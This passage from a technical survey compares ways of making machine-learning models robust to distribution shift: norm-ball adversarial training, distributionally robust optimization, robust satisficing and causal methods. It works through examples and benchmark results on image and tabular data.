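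Addepalli and colleagues show a frog image that looks partly like a deer after an attack of size 16/255, while other attacks of the same size leave the animal easy to recognize. Training the network to label all of these images "frog" gives it contradictory signals, which they believe explains much of the accuracy lost on unaltered images.

They therefore also measured accuracy at 16/255 with two attacks that do not use gradients and that tend to leave the image recognizable. Their large network scored 35.3% under these attacks and 26.6% under AutoAttack. The difference of nearly nine points may arise because the gradient-free attacks miss real errors, because AutoAttack changes the true label of some images, or both. The test can't separate these causes.

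The perturbation size at which an image's correct label starts to change varies between images. Addepalli and colleagues treat 8/255 as safe for CIFAR-10, but the small human study by Bartoldson and colleagues found exceptions even at that size. Contrast seems to matter. In the examples Addepalli and colleagues examined, high-contrast images remained recognizable under large perturbations, while low-contrast images turned into something else at much smaller sizes. A radius that is too large for a low-contrast image can therefore be smaller than necessary for a high-contrast one.

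## Why do real shifts often fall outside the ball?

Most attacks in the previous section exceeded the training radius but were of the same kind as the changes seen in training. Shifts in real use often differ in kind as well. For example, a camera may move slightly, a clerk may enter salaries in the wrong unit, or people in the same jobs may start to earn less. Whether a ball contains such a shift depends on how distance is measured as much as on the radius. Under the usual distance measures, some harmless changes are very large and some common ones are infinite.

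### A square that moves by one pixel

If a white square 16 pixels wide moves one pixel to the right on the black background of a 32-by-32-pixel color image, 16 pixels turn black on one side and 16 turn white on the other. Each pixel has three color values, so 96 values change by the full range. The table compares this with other changes, including one to a second image that shows only a white spot, 5 by 6 pixels, on black.

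| Change | Maximum norm | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|
| Every value changes by 8/255 | 0.03 | 1.7 |
| The white square dims by a tenth | 0.1 | 2.8 |
| The square moves by one pixel | 1 | 9.8 |
| The spot in the second image disappears | 1 | 9.5 |
| The square disappears | 1 | 27.7 |

Under the maximum norm, moving the square is a change of size 1, the largest possible distance between two images. A pointwise ball that allows this move therefore contains every image, so no certificate over it can be useful. A Euclidean ball of radius 9.8 allows the move but also lets an adversary erase the spot in the second image, so no classifier can tell a spot from a blank image throughout the ball. Changing the radius solves neither problem. A distance designed for one kind of change, like the one Kumar and colleagues use for color shifts, solves them only for that kind.

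The distance between distributions can be small even when every image moves far. If the training images show the square in every position equally often, moving each square by one pixel produces almost the same collection of images, so the size of the shift is close to zero. The move is a large shift only if the square was always in the same place during training.

For records in a table, the designer also has to decide how many years of age count as much as one year of schooling or a different occupation. Errors in a few records can add more distance than a change that affects everybody. If salaries average 50,000 dollars and everyone gets a 5% raise, the order-1 distance is 2,500. If instead one record in a thousand lists a 50,000-dollar salary as 5,000,000 because it was entered in cents, the distance is 4,950. *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO* (Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee) points out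 that a Wasserstein ball suits sampling error and small local movements of the data, and that outliers can greatly distort the distance.

### Trained for one attack, tested with another

A network trained to resist one kind of perturbation may or may not resist another. In a comparison by Ganz and colleagues, the network trained for maximum-norm attacks resisted Euclidean attacks of size 0.5 almost as well as the network trained for them, but the Euclidean-trained network did badly under maximum-norm attacks. Neither ball contains the other, since the Euclidean ball allows a single color value to change by 127 levels, while the maximum-norm ball allows changes with greater Euclidean length.

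Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, study the case where the new attacker can make every change seen in training and others besides. They split the network into a part that computes features from the image and a classifier that uses those features. The variation $V$ is the largest distance between the features of any two images that the attacker can produce from the same original, averaged over originals. If the classifier has Lipschitz constant $\sigma$ and the loss has Lipschitz constant $\rho$, then

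$$R_{\text{new}}(f)-R_{\text{train}}(f)\ \le\ \rho\,\sigma\,V_{\text{new}},$$

where the two terms on the left are the expected losses under the new attack and under the training attack. The proof compares both with the unaltered image. The loss under the training attack is at least the loss on that image, because leaving the image alone is one of the attacker's options. The new attack can move the features by at most the variation, and the classifier and the loss magnify this by at most $\sigma$ and $\rho$.

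The designer cannot measure $V_{\text{new}}$ without knowing the new attack. Dai and colleagues therefore assume that low variation under the training attack implies fairly low variation under the new one. This is reasonable if the new attack is a larger version of the old one. For features that are weighted sums of pixel values, doubling a maximum-norm radius exactly doubles the variation, except where pixel values reach the limits of the color scale. But low variation under pixel noise does not guarantee low variation when an object moves or a picture changes color, especially in a deep network.

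The bound is a reason to penalize variation during training. Doing so improved accuracy under unforeseen attacks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, a small subset of ImageNet. The penalty worked best with perceptual adversarial training, a method by Laidlaw and colleagues that measures changes to an image with LPIPS, a learned distance meant to match human perception. Adding the penalty improved accuracy under LPIPS attacks by 21%. The combination also had the highest accuracy reported at the time against a mixture of maximum-norm, Euclidean, warping and recoloring attacks.

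However, these four kinds of attack were not entirely new to the network because, as Dai and colleagues note, the LPIPS ball already contains a large portion of them. Part of the success therefore comes from training on a ball that covers more kinds of change, which makes it weaker evidence of robustness to changes outside that ball.

### Do small norm balls test anything useful?

Gilmer and colleagues argued in 2018 that small norm balls rarely match the changes that attackers make or that arise in the environment. A spammer can rewrite a message completely, and someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover it or turn it around. Neither has any reason to keep the change imperceptible. Environmental shifts come from things like fog, dirt and new cameras, not from a search for the worst pattern of pixel noise. Dai and colleagues likewise call it unrealistic to assume that an attacker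 will stay within a known norm ball.

Defenders of norm balls reply that these balls provide a minimal, measurable test. Changing pixels by a few color levels usually doesn't change the right answer, so a model that fails has a clear defect. Other researchers can also repeat the test.

This reply is strongest when the real attacker could also make the small changes. Such an attacker can do at least as much damage as one confined to the ball, so a model that fails inside the ball would fail against the real attacker too. Passing the test proves much less, since the attacker may be able to do more damage with changes outside the ball. For natural changes, neither result carries over automatically. A network that misclassifies every attacked image might still work well in fog, because fog does not contain the worst pixel noise, and resisting every attack does not guarantee that a network will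 work in fog. Norm-ball tests are therefore useful for rejecting models that must withstand attackers, but they predict accuracy in a new environment poorly.

### When the same person gets a different label

A larger problem arises when labels change, because the certificates by Sinha and colleagues and by Kumar and colleagues put an infinite cost on this. If $\pi_y$ is the share of examples with label $y$, and $P_y$ and $Q_y$ are the distributions of their inputs, the order-1 distance becomes

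$$W_1(P,Q)=\sum_y \pi_y\,W_1(P_y,Q_y)$$

if all label shares are the same under $P$ and $Q$, and infinity otherwise.

Suppose half of the people in a data set are clerks and half are drivers, and everyone in the same job has an identical record. In training, 60% of the clerks and 50% of the drivers have high incomes. If the share among clerks falls to 50% and nothing else changes, the shift is infinitely large, even though the inputs are the same as before. If the share among drivers also rises to 60%, the overall share of high earners stays constant and the shift is finite. The optimal transport plan then moves 5% of the population, labeled "high", from clerk to driver and another 5%, labeled "low", from driver to clerk, so the size of the shift is 0.1 times the distance between the two records.

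A conditional shift can therefore lie inside such a ball only if changes elsewhere in the population happen to offset it. Otherwise, no radius is large enough to include it.

Real shifts often change label shares, which appears to matter for accuracy. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, tested 19 kinds of model on 15 real shifts. A model's accuracy before the shift and the change in label shares together explained 99% of the variation in accuracy after the shift. This correlation does not prove that the change in label shares caused the loss of accuracy.

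### Paying to change a label

The designer can instead set a finite price $\kappa$ for changing a label:

$$d\big((x,y),(x',y')\big)=\|x-x'\|+\kappa\cdot\mathbf 1[y\ne y'].$$

The last factor is 1 if the labels differ and 0 otherwise. An order-1 ball of radius $r$ then contains every distribution in which a fraction $r/\kappa$ of the labels have changed.

When there are two labels and the inputs are fixed, a worst-case shift changes the labels of examples that the classifier gets right. With $r/\kappa=0.1$, this adds ten percentage points to every classifier's error rate, capped at 100%. The ball then gives no reason to prefer one classifier to another, just as an order-1 ball does not affect the newsvendor's order.

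With cross-entropy, the ball does affect training, but crudely. Suppose the inputs fully determine the training labels, and a model gives the right label a probability of 0.99 on every example. If 10% of the labels can change, its worst-case loss is about 0.47. A model that gives the right label a probability of 0.90 has a worst-case loss of about 0.33, the lowest possible. If half the labels can change, the best probability is 0.50, so the model's predictions contain no information.

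Real conditional shifts are usually concentrated in particular groups. When Liu and colleagues compared California with Puerto Rico, they found that the rule differed greatly between the two for college-educated people in business and education jobs. A designer who knew this could make the model less confident about those people alone. A ball that penalizes all label changes equally has to allow for changes everywhere, including in groups where the old rule still holds.

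Balls based on divergences also include conditional shifts, because they contain reweightings of the training examples. For example, weighting the high-earning clerks by 0.83 and the other clerks by 1.25 reduces the share of high earners among clerks from 60% to 50%. This works only if both labels occur among the clerks in the training data. The ball also contains many other reweightings, most of which will never occur.

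### How common are conditional shifts?

*Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (2026) lists new marketing campaigns, natural disasters and expansion into new markets as sources of shift. It also describes a deployed model whose accuracy fell substantially because the inputs and the rule linking them to outputs changed together. Researchers have to estimate how much of the drop in accuracy came from each change to find out which matters more.

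Liu and colleagues do this with a method from Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*. It uses a shared distribution $S$ of inputs, which gives weight only to inputs that are common in both places. If $e_P(x)$ and $e_Q(x)$ are the model's error rates at input $x$ under the old and the new rule, then

$$R_Q-R_P=\big(\mathbb E_S[e_P]-\mathbb E_P[e_P]\big)+\mathbb E_S[e_Q-e_P]+\big(\mathbb E_Q[e_Q]-\mathbb E_S[e_Q]\big).$$

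The middle term is the loss due to conditional shift, and the other two are due to the change in inputs.

For instance, suppose the share of older people rises from 20% to 80%. The model's error rate stays at 5% for young people but rises from 20% to 30% for older people because the rule has changed for them. The total error rate rises from 8% to 25%. With the formula for $S$ that Liu and colleagues use, the shared distribution has equal numbers of both groups, so the conditional shift accounts for 5 points of the 17-point increase and the change in inputs accounts for the other 12.

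The result depends on the choice of $S$. If $S$ had the same mix of ages as the new population, the conditional shift would account for 8 points. According to Liu and colleagues, though, the general conclusions are not very sensitive to this choice in practice.

The 2023 version of the study considered 22 settings, each with one training population and up to 50 test populations. Across them, accuracy fell by more than five points in 350 pairs of populations, and conditional shift accounted for over half of the drop in 280 (80%) of those pairs. The main exceptions were changes over time and traffic accidents, where changes in the inputs often accounted for more of the drop. Many shifts were mild. For a model trained on incomes in California, accuracy fell by more than five points in only 14 of 50 other places.

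The researchers suspect that conditional shifts are common in tables because tables omit relevant causes, such as local economic conditions. They expect fewer in photographs and text, where the input usually contains most of what someone needs to label it. Their data come only from the US census and traffic records, so the 80% may not apply to medicine or other fields.

### Did robust training help?

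An August 2025 version of the study, with Wang as first author, extended the comparison to 8 tabular data sets, 172 pairs of distributions, 45 methods and 90,000 configurations. Conditional shifts were again the most common kind. Robust methods performed no better than ordinary ones, and the type of model and how it was tuned mattered more than the ball's shape or radius.

The 2023 version shows how large the differences are for seven selected shifts. Its DRO methods reweight the examples rather than use Wasserstein balls. CVaR-DRO minimizes the average loss on the hardest fraction of the examples, such as the hardest 10%. Chi-squared DRO limits the average squared deviation of the weights from 1. Both trained the same kind of neural network as the ordinary method in the table. XGBoost, an ordinary method that combines many decision trees, is a second comparison. The figures are percent accuracies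 after the shift.

| Shift | Share of drop due to conditional shift | Ordinary network | CVaR-DRO | CVaR-DRO without outliers | Chi-squared DRO | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 89% | 68.9 | 71.7 | 72.4 | 73.2 | 71.7 |
| Moving house, Mississippi to Hawaii | 82% | 76.4 | 78.3 | 78.6 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Taxi rides, New York to Bogotá | 100% | 73.8 | 73.8 | 74.3 | 73.0 | 73.0 |
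| Health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 62% | 66.4 | 61.7 | 66.9 | 60.9 | 70.1 |
| Accidents, California to Oregon | 60% | 63.5 | 64.8 | 63.9 | 64.0 | 65.4 |
| Health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 13% | 70.5 | 67.5 | 70.7 | 64.2 | 71.6 |
| Income, young to old | 0% | 81.6 | 81.4 | 81.0 | 81.2 | 81.6 |
| Average | | 71.6 | 71.3 | 72.5 | 70.7 | 72.1 |

The averages differ by less than two points, but the differences on individual shifts are much larger. Chi-squared DRO did 4.3 points better than the ordinary network in Puerto Rico and 6.3 points worse on the change from 2010 to 2017. A designer who doesn't know which shift will occur could not tell from these results whether DRO would help.

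The fifth column shows a variant that discards the training examples with the highest losses before reweighting the rest. It comes from *DORO* (2021), which explains that DRO gives outliers large weights because their losses are high, which lowers accuracy and makes training unstable. The variant was better than the ordinary network on six of the seven shifts, but most of these gains are smaller than one point, and the largest, in Puerto Rico, is smaller than the variation between the variant's runs.

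DRO's advantage over XGBoost in Hawaii is also hard to interpret. XGBoost fell from 80.0% in Mississippi to 71.2%, while chi-squared DRO rose from 76.3% to 78.4%. A model that predicts the same answer for nearly everyone could produce a similar result if that answer is more common in Hawaii.

The comparison partly confounds the method with the type of model, because Liu and colleagues did not combine DRO with decision trees, which are difficult to adapt to it. But a later analysis of 10,000 DRO models varied the type of model, the distance, the radius and the tuning method. In a 2024 talk, *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, Namkoong reports that the type of model had the largest effect, while the effect of the ball varied across prediction tasks. DRO did not reliably improve accuracy even in the worst state.

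One possible reason is that the worst-case distributions don't resemble real ones. In an experiment Namkoong describes, training tree-based models on the worst-case distribution from a Kullback–Leibler ball improved their accuracy in the worst of 50 states but greatly reduced their overall accuracy across the states. Allowing only the variables that had changed most to shift didn't resolve the problem, because the results depended heavily on which variables the researchers selected.

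Labeled data from the new population helped more reliably. When Liu and colleagues used Puerto Rico data to choose the settings, both DRO and tree-based methods improved substantially. Adding 250 labeled examples from the group with the largest change in the rule improved accuracy more than 250 random examples from Puerto Rico did. Better variables helped only in some places. Including English ability removed most of the drop in Puerto Rico but made no significant difference in South Dakota.

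### Results from other benchmarks

The shifts in TableShift include new schools, new regions, other types of health insurance and patients with longer hospital stays. They combine covariate, conditional and label shifts in unknown proportions. Well-tuned tree-based models lost between 1 and 34 points of accuracy. Gardner and colleagues found no method that consistently beat the ordinary ones, which agrees with the results above.

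Some robust methods in TableShift narrowed the gap between accuracy before and after the shift, but lowered accuracy before it. A smaller gap is not necessarily an improvement. A model that falls from 78% to 74% has a smaller gap than one that falls from 85% to 75%, but it is less accurate both before and after the shift.

Results from the two benchmarks seem to conflict on whether accuracy before a shift predicts accuracy afterwards. Gardner and colleagues found a strong linear correlation of 0.81 in TableShift. Liu and colleagues found that accuracy before the shift explained 84% of the variation in accuracy afterwards for the change from young to old people, but only 19% for the move to Puerto Rico. The difference may arise because TableShift pools 15 prediction tasks, so part of its correlation may only reflect that easy tasks remain easy after a shift. Liu and colleagues compare models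 on a single task, which is closer to the choice a designer faces.

Robust training has a better record when the shift only changes the sizes of existing groups. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) compares methods on five data sets by average accuracy and accuracy on the worst group. None of the methods below received the true group labels.

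| Method | Average accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 72.1% | 44.7% |
| XGBoost | 72.9% | 46.0% |
| Chi-squared DRO | 70.0% | 47.8% |
| Kullback–Leibler DRO | 69.0% | 43.2% |
| LoCalPFN | 73.4% | 47.4% |

Chi-squared DRO had the highest worst-group accuracy of these, three points above the ordinary network, but its average accuracy was two points below the network's. Kullback–Leibler DRO was worse on both measures. LoCalPFN, a pretrained model for tables that looks up similar training examples, came within half a point of chi-squared DRO on the worst group and was over three points more accurate on average.

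An earlier comparison is less favorable to DRO. In *Subgroup Robustness Grows on Trees*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2022) trained more than 340,000 model configurations on eight data sets and found that ordinary tree-based models performed well on subgroups, even compared with methods designed for robustness or fairness.

DRO can also help when a model affects who remains in its training data. Namkoong gives the example of an autocomplete service. If it works badly for a minority, those users may leave, so the next round of training has even fewer examples from them. In the autocomplete experiment, DRO kept the minority's share stable and performance more even over time. Reweighting can represent this shift because it changes the size of a group already in the data.

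Researchers are also changing the balls. Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026), in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, consider shifts in which a small fraction of the data may change arbitrarily. The worst-case loss can then be infinite, so they first use the data to learn a region that contains most of the probability. Their method gave competitive results on geographic and demographic shifts.

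The largest comparison for conditional shifts is *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024). It tested 22 algorithms, including DRO with Wasserstein balls, on all 7,650 ways to train on one US state (or Washington, D.C.) and test on another across three prediction tasks. The paper's own method writes each record as a sentence, converts the sentence into numbers with a language model, and trains a small neural network on these numbers. Zeng, Liu and colleagues chose the method's settings using 32 labeled examples from the new state. Among the pairs of states where the best method led by more than one point, theirs came first in 85% for income, 78% for moving house and 45% for health insurance. The other methods, robust or not, together won at most 15% of these pairs for income.

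Also training the small network on 32 labeled examples from the new state raised these shares to 86%, 86% and 56%. On health insurance, it improved performance by an average of 1.2 points over all pairs of states and 5.4 points over the 500 hardest pairs.

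## Can protection weaken gradually instead of ending at a radius?

A guarantee with a radius of 1 covers a shift of size 0.99 but not one of size 1.01. Robust satisficing avoids this cutoff by limiting how fast the expected loss can rise as the shift grows. Causal methods can work without a limit on the shift's size, but the designer has to specify which parts of the world may change. Monitoring postpones the decision until deployment data arrive.

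### A target instead of a radius

In 1959 Herbert Simon described how people facing complex decisions often settle for a result that is good enough instead of looking for the best one, which he called satisficing. Long, Sim and Zhou (2022), in *Robust Satisficing*, turn this idea into an optimization method. The designer sets a target $\tau$ for the expected loss, somewhat above $\tau_0$, the lowest average loss that any model achieves on the training data. Training then looks for the model whose loss can exceed the target by the least per unit of Wasserstein distance:

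$$\min_{f,\,k\ge 0}\ k\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell_f]\le\tau+k\,W_1(\hat P,Q)\quad\text{for every }Q.$$

Setting $Q=\hat P$ shows that the model must meet the target on the training data. The permitted loss then rises linearly with distance from $\hat P$, with slope $k$. With a target of 0.1 and a slope of 0.5, the expected loss is at most 0.2 at a distance of 0.2 and at most 0.6 at a distance of 1.

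Long, Sim and Zhou argue that a target is easier to choose than a radius because it has the same unit as the loss. A manager may be able to say that costs 5% above the minimum are acceptable, but few could name a suitable Wasserstein distance.

The constraint covers every distribution, but training doesn't have to search through them. As in the dual of DRO, a charge of $k$ per unit of distance lets us treat each training example separately, and the constraint becomes

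$$H_f(k)=\frac1n\sum_i\sup_z\big[\ell_f(z)-k\,d(z,z_i)\big]\le\tau.$$

The fixed-price training of Sinha and colleagues uses the same average. The three methods differ in which number the designer fixes.

| Method | Fixed in advance | What training minimizes |
|---|---|---|
| DRO | Radius $r$ | $kr+H_f(k)$, over models and prices |
| Fixed-price training | Price $g$ | $H_f(g)$, over models |
| Robust satisficing | Target $\tau$ | $k$, over models with $H_f(k)\le\tau$ |

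(Sinha and colleagues use squared distance as the cost. With that cost, the satisficing guarantee rises in proportion to the squared order-2 distance.)

The rows below show the effect of changing only the target for the classifier whose four training examples lie at distances 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 from an error.

| Target error rate | Lowest slope | Bound at distance 0.02 | Bound at 0.1 | Bound at 0.3 |
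|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 20% | 100% | vacuous |
| 12.5% | 5 | 22.5% | 62.5% | vacuous |
| 31% | 2.5 | 36% | 56% | vacuous |
| 53% | 1.25 | 56% | 66% | 91% |

A low target gives the best bound for small shifts, and a high target gives the best bound for large ones. The guarantee no longer stops at a radius, but the designer's choice of target still determines which shift sizes it suits. For large enough shifts, the bound on the error rate reaches 100% and guarantees nothing.

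The choice of distance still matters, because the permitted loss is infinite for any shift whose distance is infinite. This includes changes in label shares if the distance between examples with different labels is infinite. It also includes shifts that introduce new inputs if the method uses a divergence, as Long, Sim and Zhou point out.

### The same models by another route

Long, Sim and Zhou compare their method, satisficing, with DRO by setting the target equal to DRO's worst-case loss. DRO then keeps the loss at or below the target throughout the ball but doesn't constrain it outside, while satisficing allows some excess over the target inside the ball and limits the excess outside. For an order-1 ball, this comparison overstates the difference, because the worst-case loss of a DRO model is concave in the radius and so can't rise faster than a straight line beyond the chosen radius.

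*On the Equivalence and Performance of Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Satisficing Models* (Wang, Ran and colleagues, 2025) shows how close the two methods are. Suppose DRO at radius $r$ chooses a model with slope $k^*$ and $H_f(k^*)=\tau^*$. If satisficing with the target $\tau^*$ could find a model with a lower slope, that model and slope would make the DRO objective $kr+H_f(k)$ smaller. This is impossible because DRO has already minimized that objective, so the DRO model is also a satisficing solution for the target $\tau^*$.

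The converse requires a loss that is convex in the model's weights and a convex set of permitted weights. The lowest slope is then a convex function $k(\tau)$ of the target $\tau$, and DRO with radius $r$ minimizes $\tau+r\,k(\tau)$. Any target strictly between the two extremes has a matching radius, $r=-1/k'(\tau)$. For example, if raising the target by 0.01 lowers the slope by 0.05, the matching radius is 0.2.

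Linear regression meets this condition, but neural networks do not. Wang, Ran and colleagues give an example where the choice is between separate options instead of continuous weights. It is essentially three candidates with costs of −2, −1 and 0 and slopes of 7, 5.5 and 3. At radius $r$, DRO picks the lowest of $7r-2$, $5.5r-1$ and $3r$. The first is lowest below a radius of 0.5 and the third above it, so DRO never chooses the second candidate, but satisficing with a cost target of −1 does.

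For convex problems, then, satisficing is another way to choose among the models that DRO already offers. A bound proved for one method also applies to the other at the matching setting. The choice of method can still affect results a great deal, because a designer rarely knows which target matches which radius.

### What a tolerance buys

Li and colleagues, whose bound for DRO appeared earlier, prove a similar one for satisficing. With high probability, the model $f_\tau$ satisfies

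$$R_Q(f_\tau)-R_Q^*\le k\,W_1(P,Q)+(\tau-\tau_0)+\big(R_P^*-R_Q^*\big)+\epsilon_n.$$

DRO shortens the distance in the bound, whereas satisficing reduces the factor that multiplies that distance. In exchange, the designer accepts extra loss on the training data, up to the tolerance $\tau-\tau_0$. The sampling error shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, which improves on the bound in *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing* (Li, Xu and Zhan, 2024), where the sampling term shrinks very slowly in high dimensions.

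Li, Xu and Zhan prove that the slope $k$ is never higher than the Lipschitz constant $L$. With a penalty of $L$ per unit of distance, moving a data point never raises the loss by more than the penalty, so the ERM model already meets any target of $\tau_0$ or more. The satisficing bound is lower than the ERM bound only when the shift is larger than $(\tau-\tau_0)/(L-k)$. For smaller shifts, the extra loss that the target allows, $\tau-\tau_0$, is greater than the reduction from the lower slope.

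The instrument from the earlier section, with loss $|1-wz|$ and a training reading of 1, shows both effects. The slope in the reading is $w$, and the training loss is $1-w$. With a tolerance of 0.6, satisficing therefore lowers both the weight and the slope from 1 to 0.4.

| Deployment reading | Size of shift | Loss of ERM, and of DRO with $r<1$ | Loss of satisficing | Satisficing bound on loss |
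|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| −1 | 2 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

At a reading of 3, the satisficing model has a tenth of ERM's loss. ERM violates the satisficing bound there, so the bound describes a real advantage. But the satisficing model has lower loss than ERM only if the reading rises above about 1.43 or falls below zero. If nothing changes, its loss is 0.6 higher than ERM's.

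The example also shows that the equivalence theorem can have little practical use. The lowest slope is $1-\tau$, so it falls by 1 for each unit added to the target, and the matching radius is 1 for every target between 0 and 1. At a radius of exactly 1, all weights are equally good under DRO, so 0.4 is one of the solutions, but the designer cannot single it out by choosing a radius.

### When even a large ball leads to no precaution

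Long, Sim and Zhou describe a stocking problem in which a hard cap on the shift gives no protection. Suppose ten stores each expect no demand but could face demand for up to 10 items. Stocking an item beforehand costs 1, and an emergency delivery costs 2. The company prepares for the worst pattern of demand that totals at most 40 items.

Putting one item in every store costs 10, but all the demand may arrive at just four stores, where the stock saves only 8. The robust solution is therefore to stock nothing for every cap up to 40. If all ten stores then sell 10 items each, the company pays 200.

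With a target of 50, satisficing puts five items in each store. The total cost is then at most 50 plus 1 per item demanded, compared with 50 plus 1.5 per item without stock. If all 100 items sell, the company pays 150 instead of 200, and if none sell it has wasted 50. Satisficing spreads its budget because its constraint also covers demand patterns far beyond the cap. Whether this is wise depends on how likely such demand is, which neither method takes into account.

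### Knowing the size or the direction

A fair comparison of DRO and satisficing must base DRO's radius and satisficing's target on the same knowledge. Li and colleagues first assume that the designer knows the size of the shift but not its direction. They use this size as DRO's radius. For satisficing, they set the target to the highest expected loss the ERM model could have within that radius.

With these settings, the two bounds include nearly equal penalties for robustness. The DRO bound has no further term for the shift because the ball covers it, but the satisficing bound still adds $k$ times the size of the shift, so this comparison favors DRO.

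The results were consistent with this in the simulation with two products and a limited stock. Demand for each product had a standard deviation of 2, and the two demands had a correlation of 0.3. Across 500 random directions, DRO generally had a lower loss than satisficing. Satisficing was worse overall than ERM, and its disadvantage grew with the size of the shift.

Much of this may come from the rule for setting the target. For a shift of 16, the rule gives a target of about 80, while the ERM order has an expected loss of about 5.5 without a shift. An order could therefore have an expected loss fourteen times as high as necessary on unshifted demand and still meet the target.

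Here too, if average demand can rise without limit, the loss eventually grows by $\sqrt{3^2+5^2}$, or about 5.8, per unit of shift, whatever the order. Satisficing can't reduce this slope, so it gives no basis for choosing between acceptable orders. Its results in such a test depend on how far the averages may move.

Li and colleagues then reverse the assumption, so that the designer knows the direction and guesses the size. DRO takes the guessed size as its radius, and satisficing takes the ERM model's loss at the guessed distribution as its target. Their theory favors satisficing if the guess is low enough:

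$$\frac{\text{guessed size}}{\text{true size}}\le 1-\frac kL.$$

For instance, if the slope is 40% of the Lipschitz constant, the guess must be at most 60% of the true size. In the instrument example, a designer who expects a reading of 1.6 would set a tolerance of 0.6. If the reading turns out to be 3, satisficing loses 0.2 and DRO with a radius of 0.6 loses 2.

Li and colleagues also tested satisficing in the two-product simulation with a true shift of 16. They drew 50 directions in which demand rose mainly for the second product, whose shortages cost more, and 50 in which it rose mainly for the first.

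When demand rose mainly for the second product, satisficing could beat both DRO and ERM if the guess was much too low. If the guess was too high, DRO did better than satisficing, although DRO's loss rose again at very high guesses. When demand rose mainly for the first product, satisficing got worse quickly as the guess increased. Like DRO, satisficing tends to protect the second product, so knowing the direction did not help much.

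### Ten stores

The ten stores in the earlier simulation each had room for 40 items and were placed at random on a 10-by-10 grid. Demand was independent across stores, with an average of 20 and a standard deviation of about 7. Regular orders cost 5, 10 or 20 per item, and moving an item between stores cost twice the distance between them. If all stores shared the rise in demand (a total distance of 4) equally, each would sell only about 1.3 more items on average, which is small compared with ordinary fluctuations.

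When the guess was much too low, satisficing cost less than both DRO and ERM. It increased regular orders moderately and saved more on emergency orders and transport.

When the guess was too high, the result depended on the price of regular orders. At a price of 5, DRO overstocked so heavily that it cost much more than satisficing. At a price of 20, DRO was more cautious. Satisficing kept ordering more as the guess rose, and could cost more than DRO and even ERM.

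Li and colleagues explain this reversal with the correspondence found by Wang, Ran and colleagues. At a price of 5, the target that would reproduce DRO's orders was much higher than the target satisficing used, but at a price of 20 it was mostly lower. Which method was more cautious therefore depended on the rules for choosing the settings, and neither was consistently better.

Satisficing had a clearer advantage in bad outcomes, with a lower 95th percentile of total cost than DRO for most guesses at all three prices. Li, Xu and Zhan also found satisficing less sensitive to its setting than DRO. That helps a designer who has to guess, but they still have to decide how much loss to tolerate.

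### Changes of any size in named places

A ball defined by a distance includes every distribution within its radius, whatever kind of change produced it. Causal methods instead describe how the data arise, with each variable depending on its direct causes. An intervention replaces the mechanism behind one variable and leaves the others unchanged. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues, 2020) uses interventions instead of a ball to define the possible shifts. Some models can then perform well on distributions that are far from the training distribution in any common metric.

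Suppose a hospital predicts the severity of a patient's disease from smoke exposure, which causes the disease, and a laboratory reading, which depends on severity. In suitable units, severity equals exposure plus random variation with variance 1, and the reading equals severity plus noise with variance 0.25. The best ordinary predictor gives the reading a weight of 0.8 and exposure a weight of 0.2. A causal predictor uses only exposure.

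Now the hospital buys a machine that adds a constant to every reading. The table shows the average squared error.

| Predictor | Weight of the reading | No change | Readings change by 1 | Readings change by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.84 | 64 |
| Best for changes up to 1 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 20 |
| Causal | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The causal predictor's error stays the same however much the readings change, but when they don't change, it is five times the ordinary predictor's. As the permitted change grows, the best weight on the reading falls toward zero. *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance* (2021) describes the same transition for anchor regression, a linear method that minimizes the worst-case squared error under interventions of bounded size. As the bound grows, the method approaches the causal solution if the data are rich enough to identify it. A bounded causal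 method also has a radius, but the radius limits a particular change, such as the error in a machine's calibration.

The causal predictor is safe only if the changes do not directly affect the outcome. If a new cause raises everyone's severity by 3, the causal predictor's squared error rises from 1 to 10. The ordinary predictor's error rises only from 0.20 to 0.56, because the laboratory reading reflects the higher severity. No predictor can withstand arbitrary changes to both the reading and severity, because withstanding any change to the reading requires ignoring it, while withstanding any change to severity requires relying on the reading completely. *Causality-oriented robustness* (2023) proves more generally that if interventions on both inputs and outcome can be arbitrarily strong, every linear model has an infinite worst-case error.

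Another difficulty is that an unrecorded factor may affect both exposure and severity, in which case a regression on exposure doesn't recover the causal effect without further information. And if the training patients smoke up to 20 cigarettes a day, the data alone can't determine what 60 would do. Christiansen and colleagues prove that extrapolating beyond the training range requires strong assumptions about the shape of the relation. Their method, NILE, assumes that the relation continues in a straight line.

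### Removing one mechanism

Sometimes a variable is useful even though the mechanism behind it will change. *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria, 2018) considers a model that diagnoses lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Cancer causes pain, and aspirin relieves it. Smoking, which the records omit, causes cancer and leads doctors to prescribe aspirin. An ordinary model learns to treat aspirin as a sign of smoking, and this inference fails at a hospital with a different prescribing policy.

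Leaving out aspirin does not solve the problem, since prescribing also affects how many patients report pain. The only fully stable choice of inputs is to use neither. Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria instead remove the prescribing mechanism from the calculation. The probability of cancer becomes proportional to

$$P(\text{cancer})\,P(\text{pain}\mid\text{cancer, aspirin}).$$

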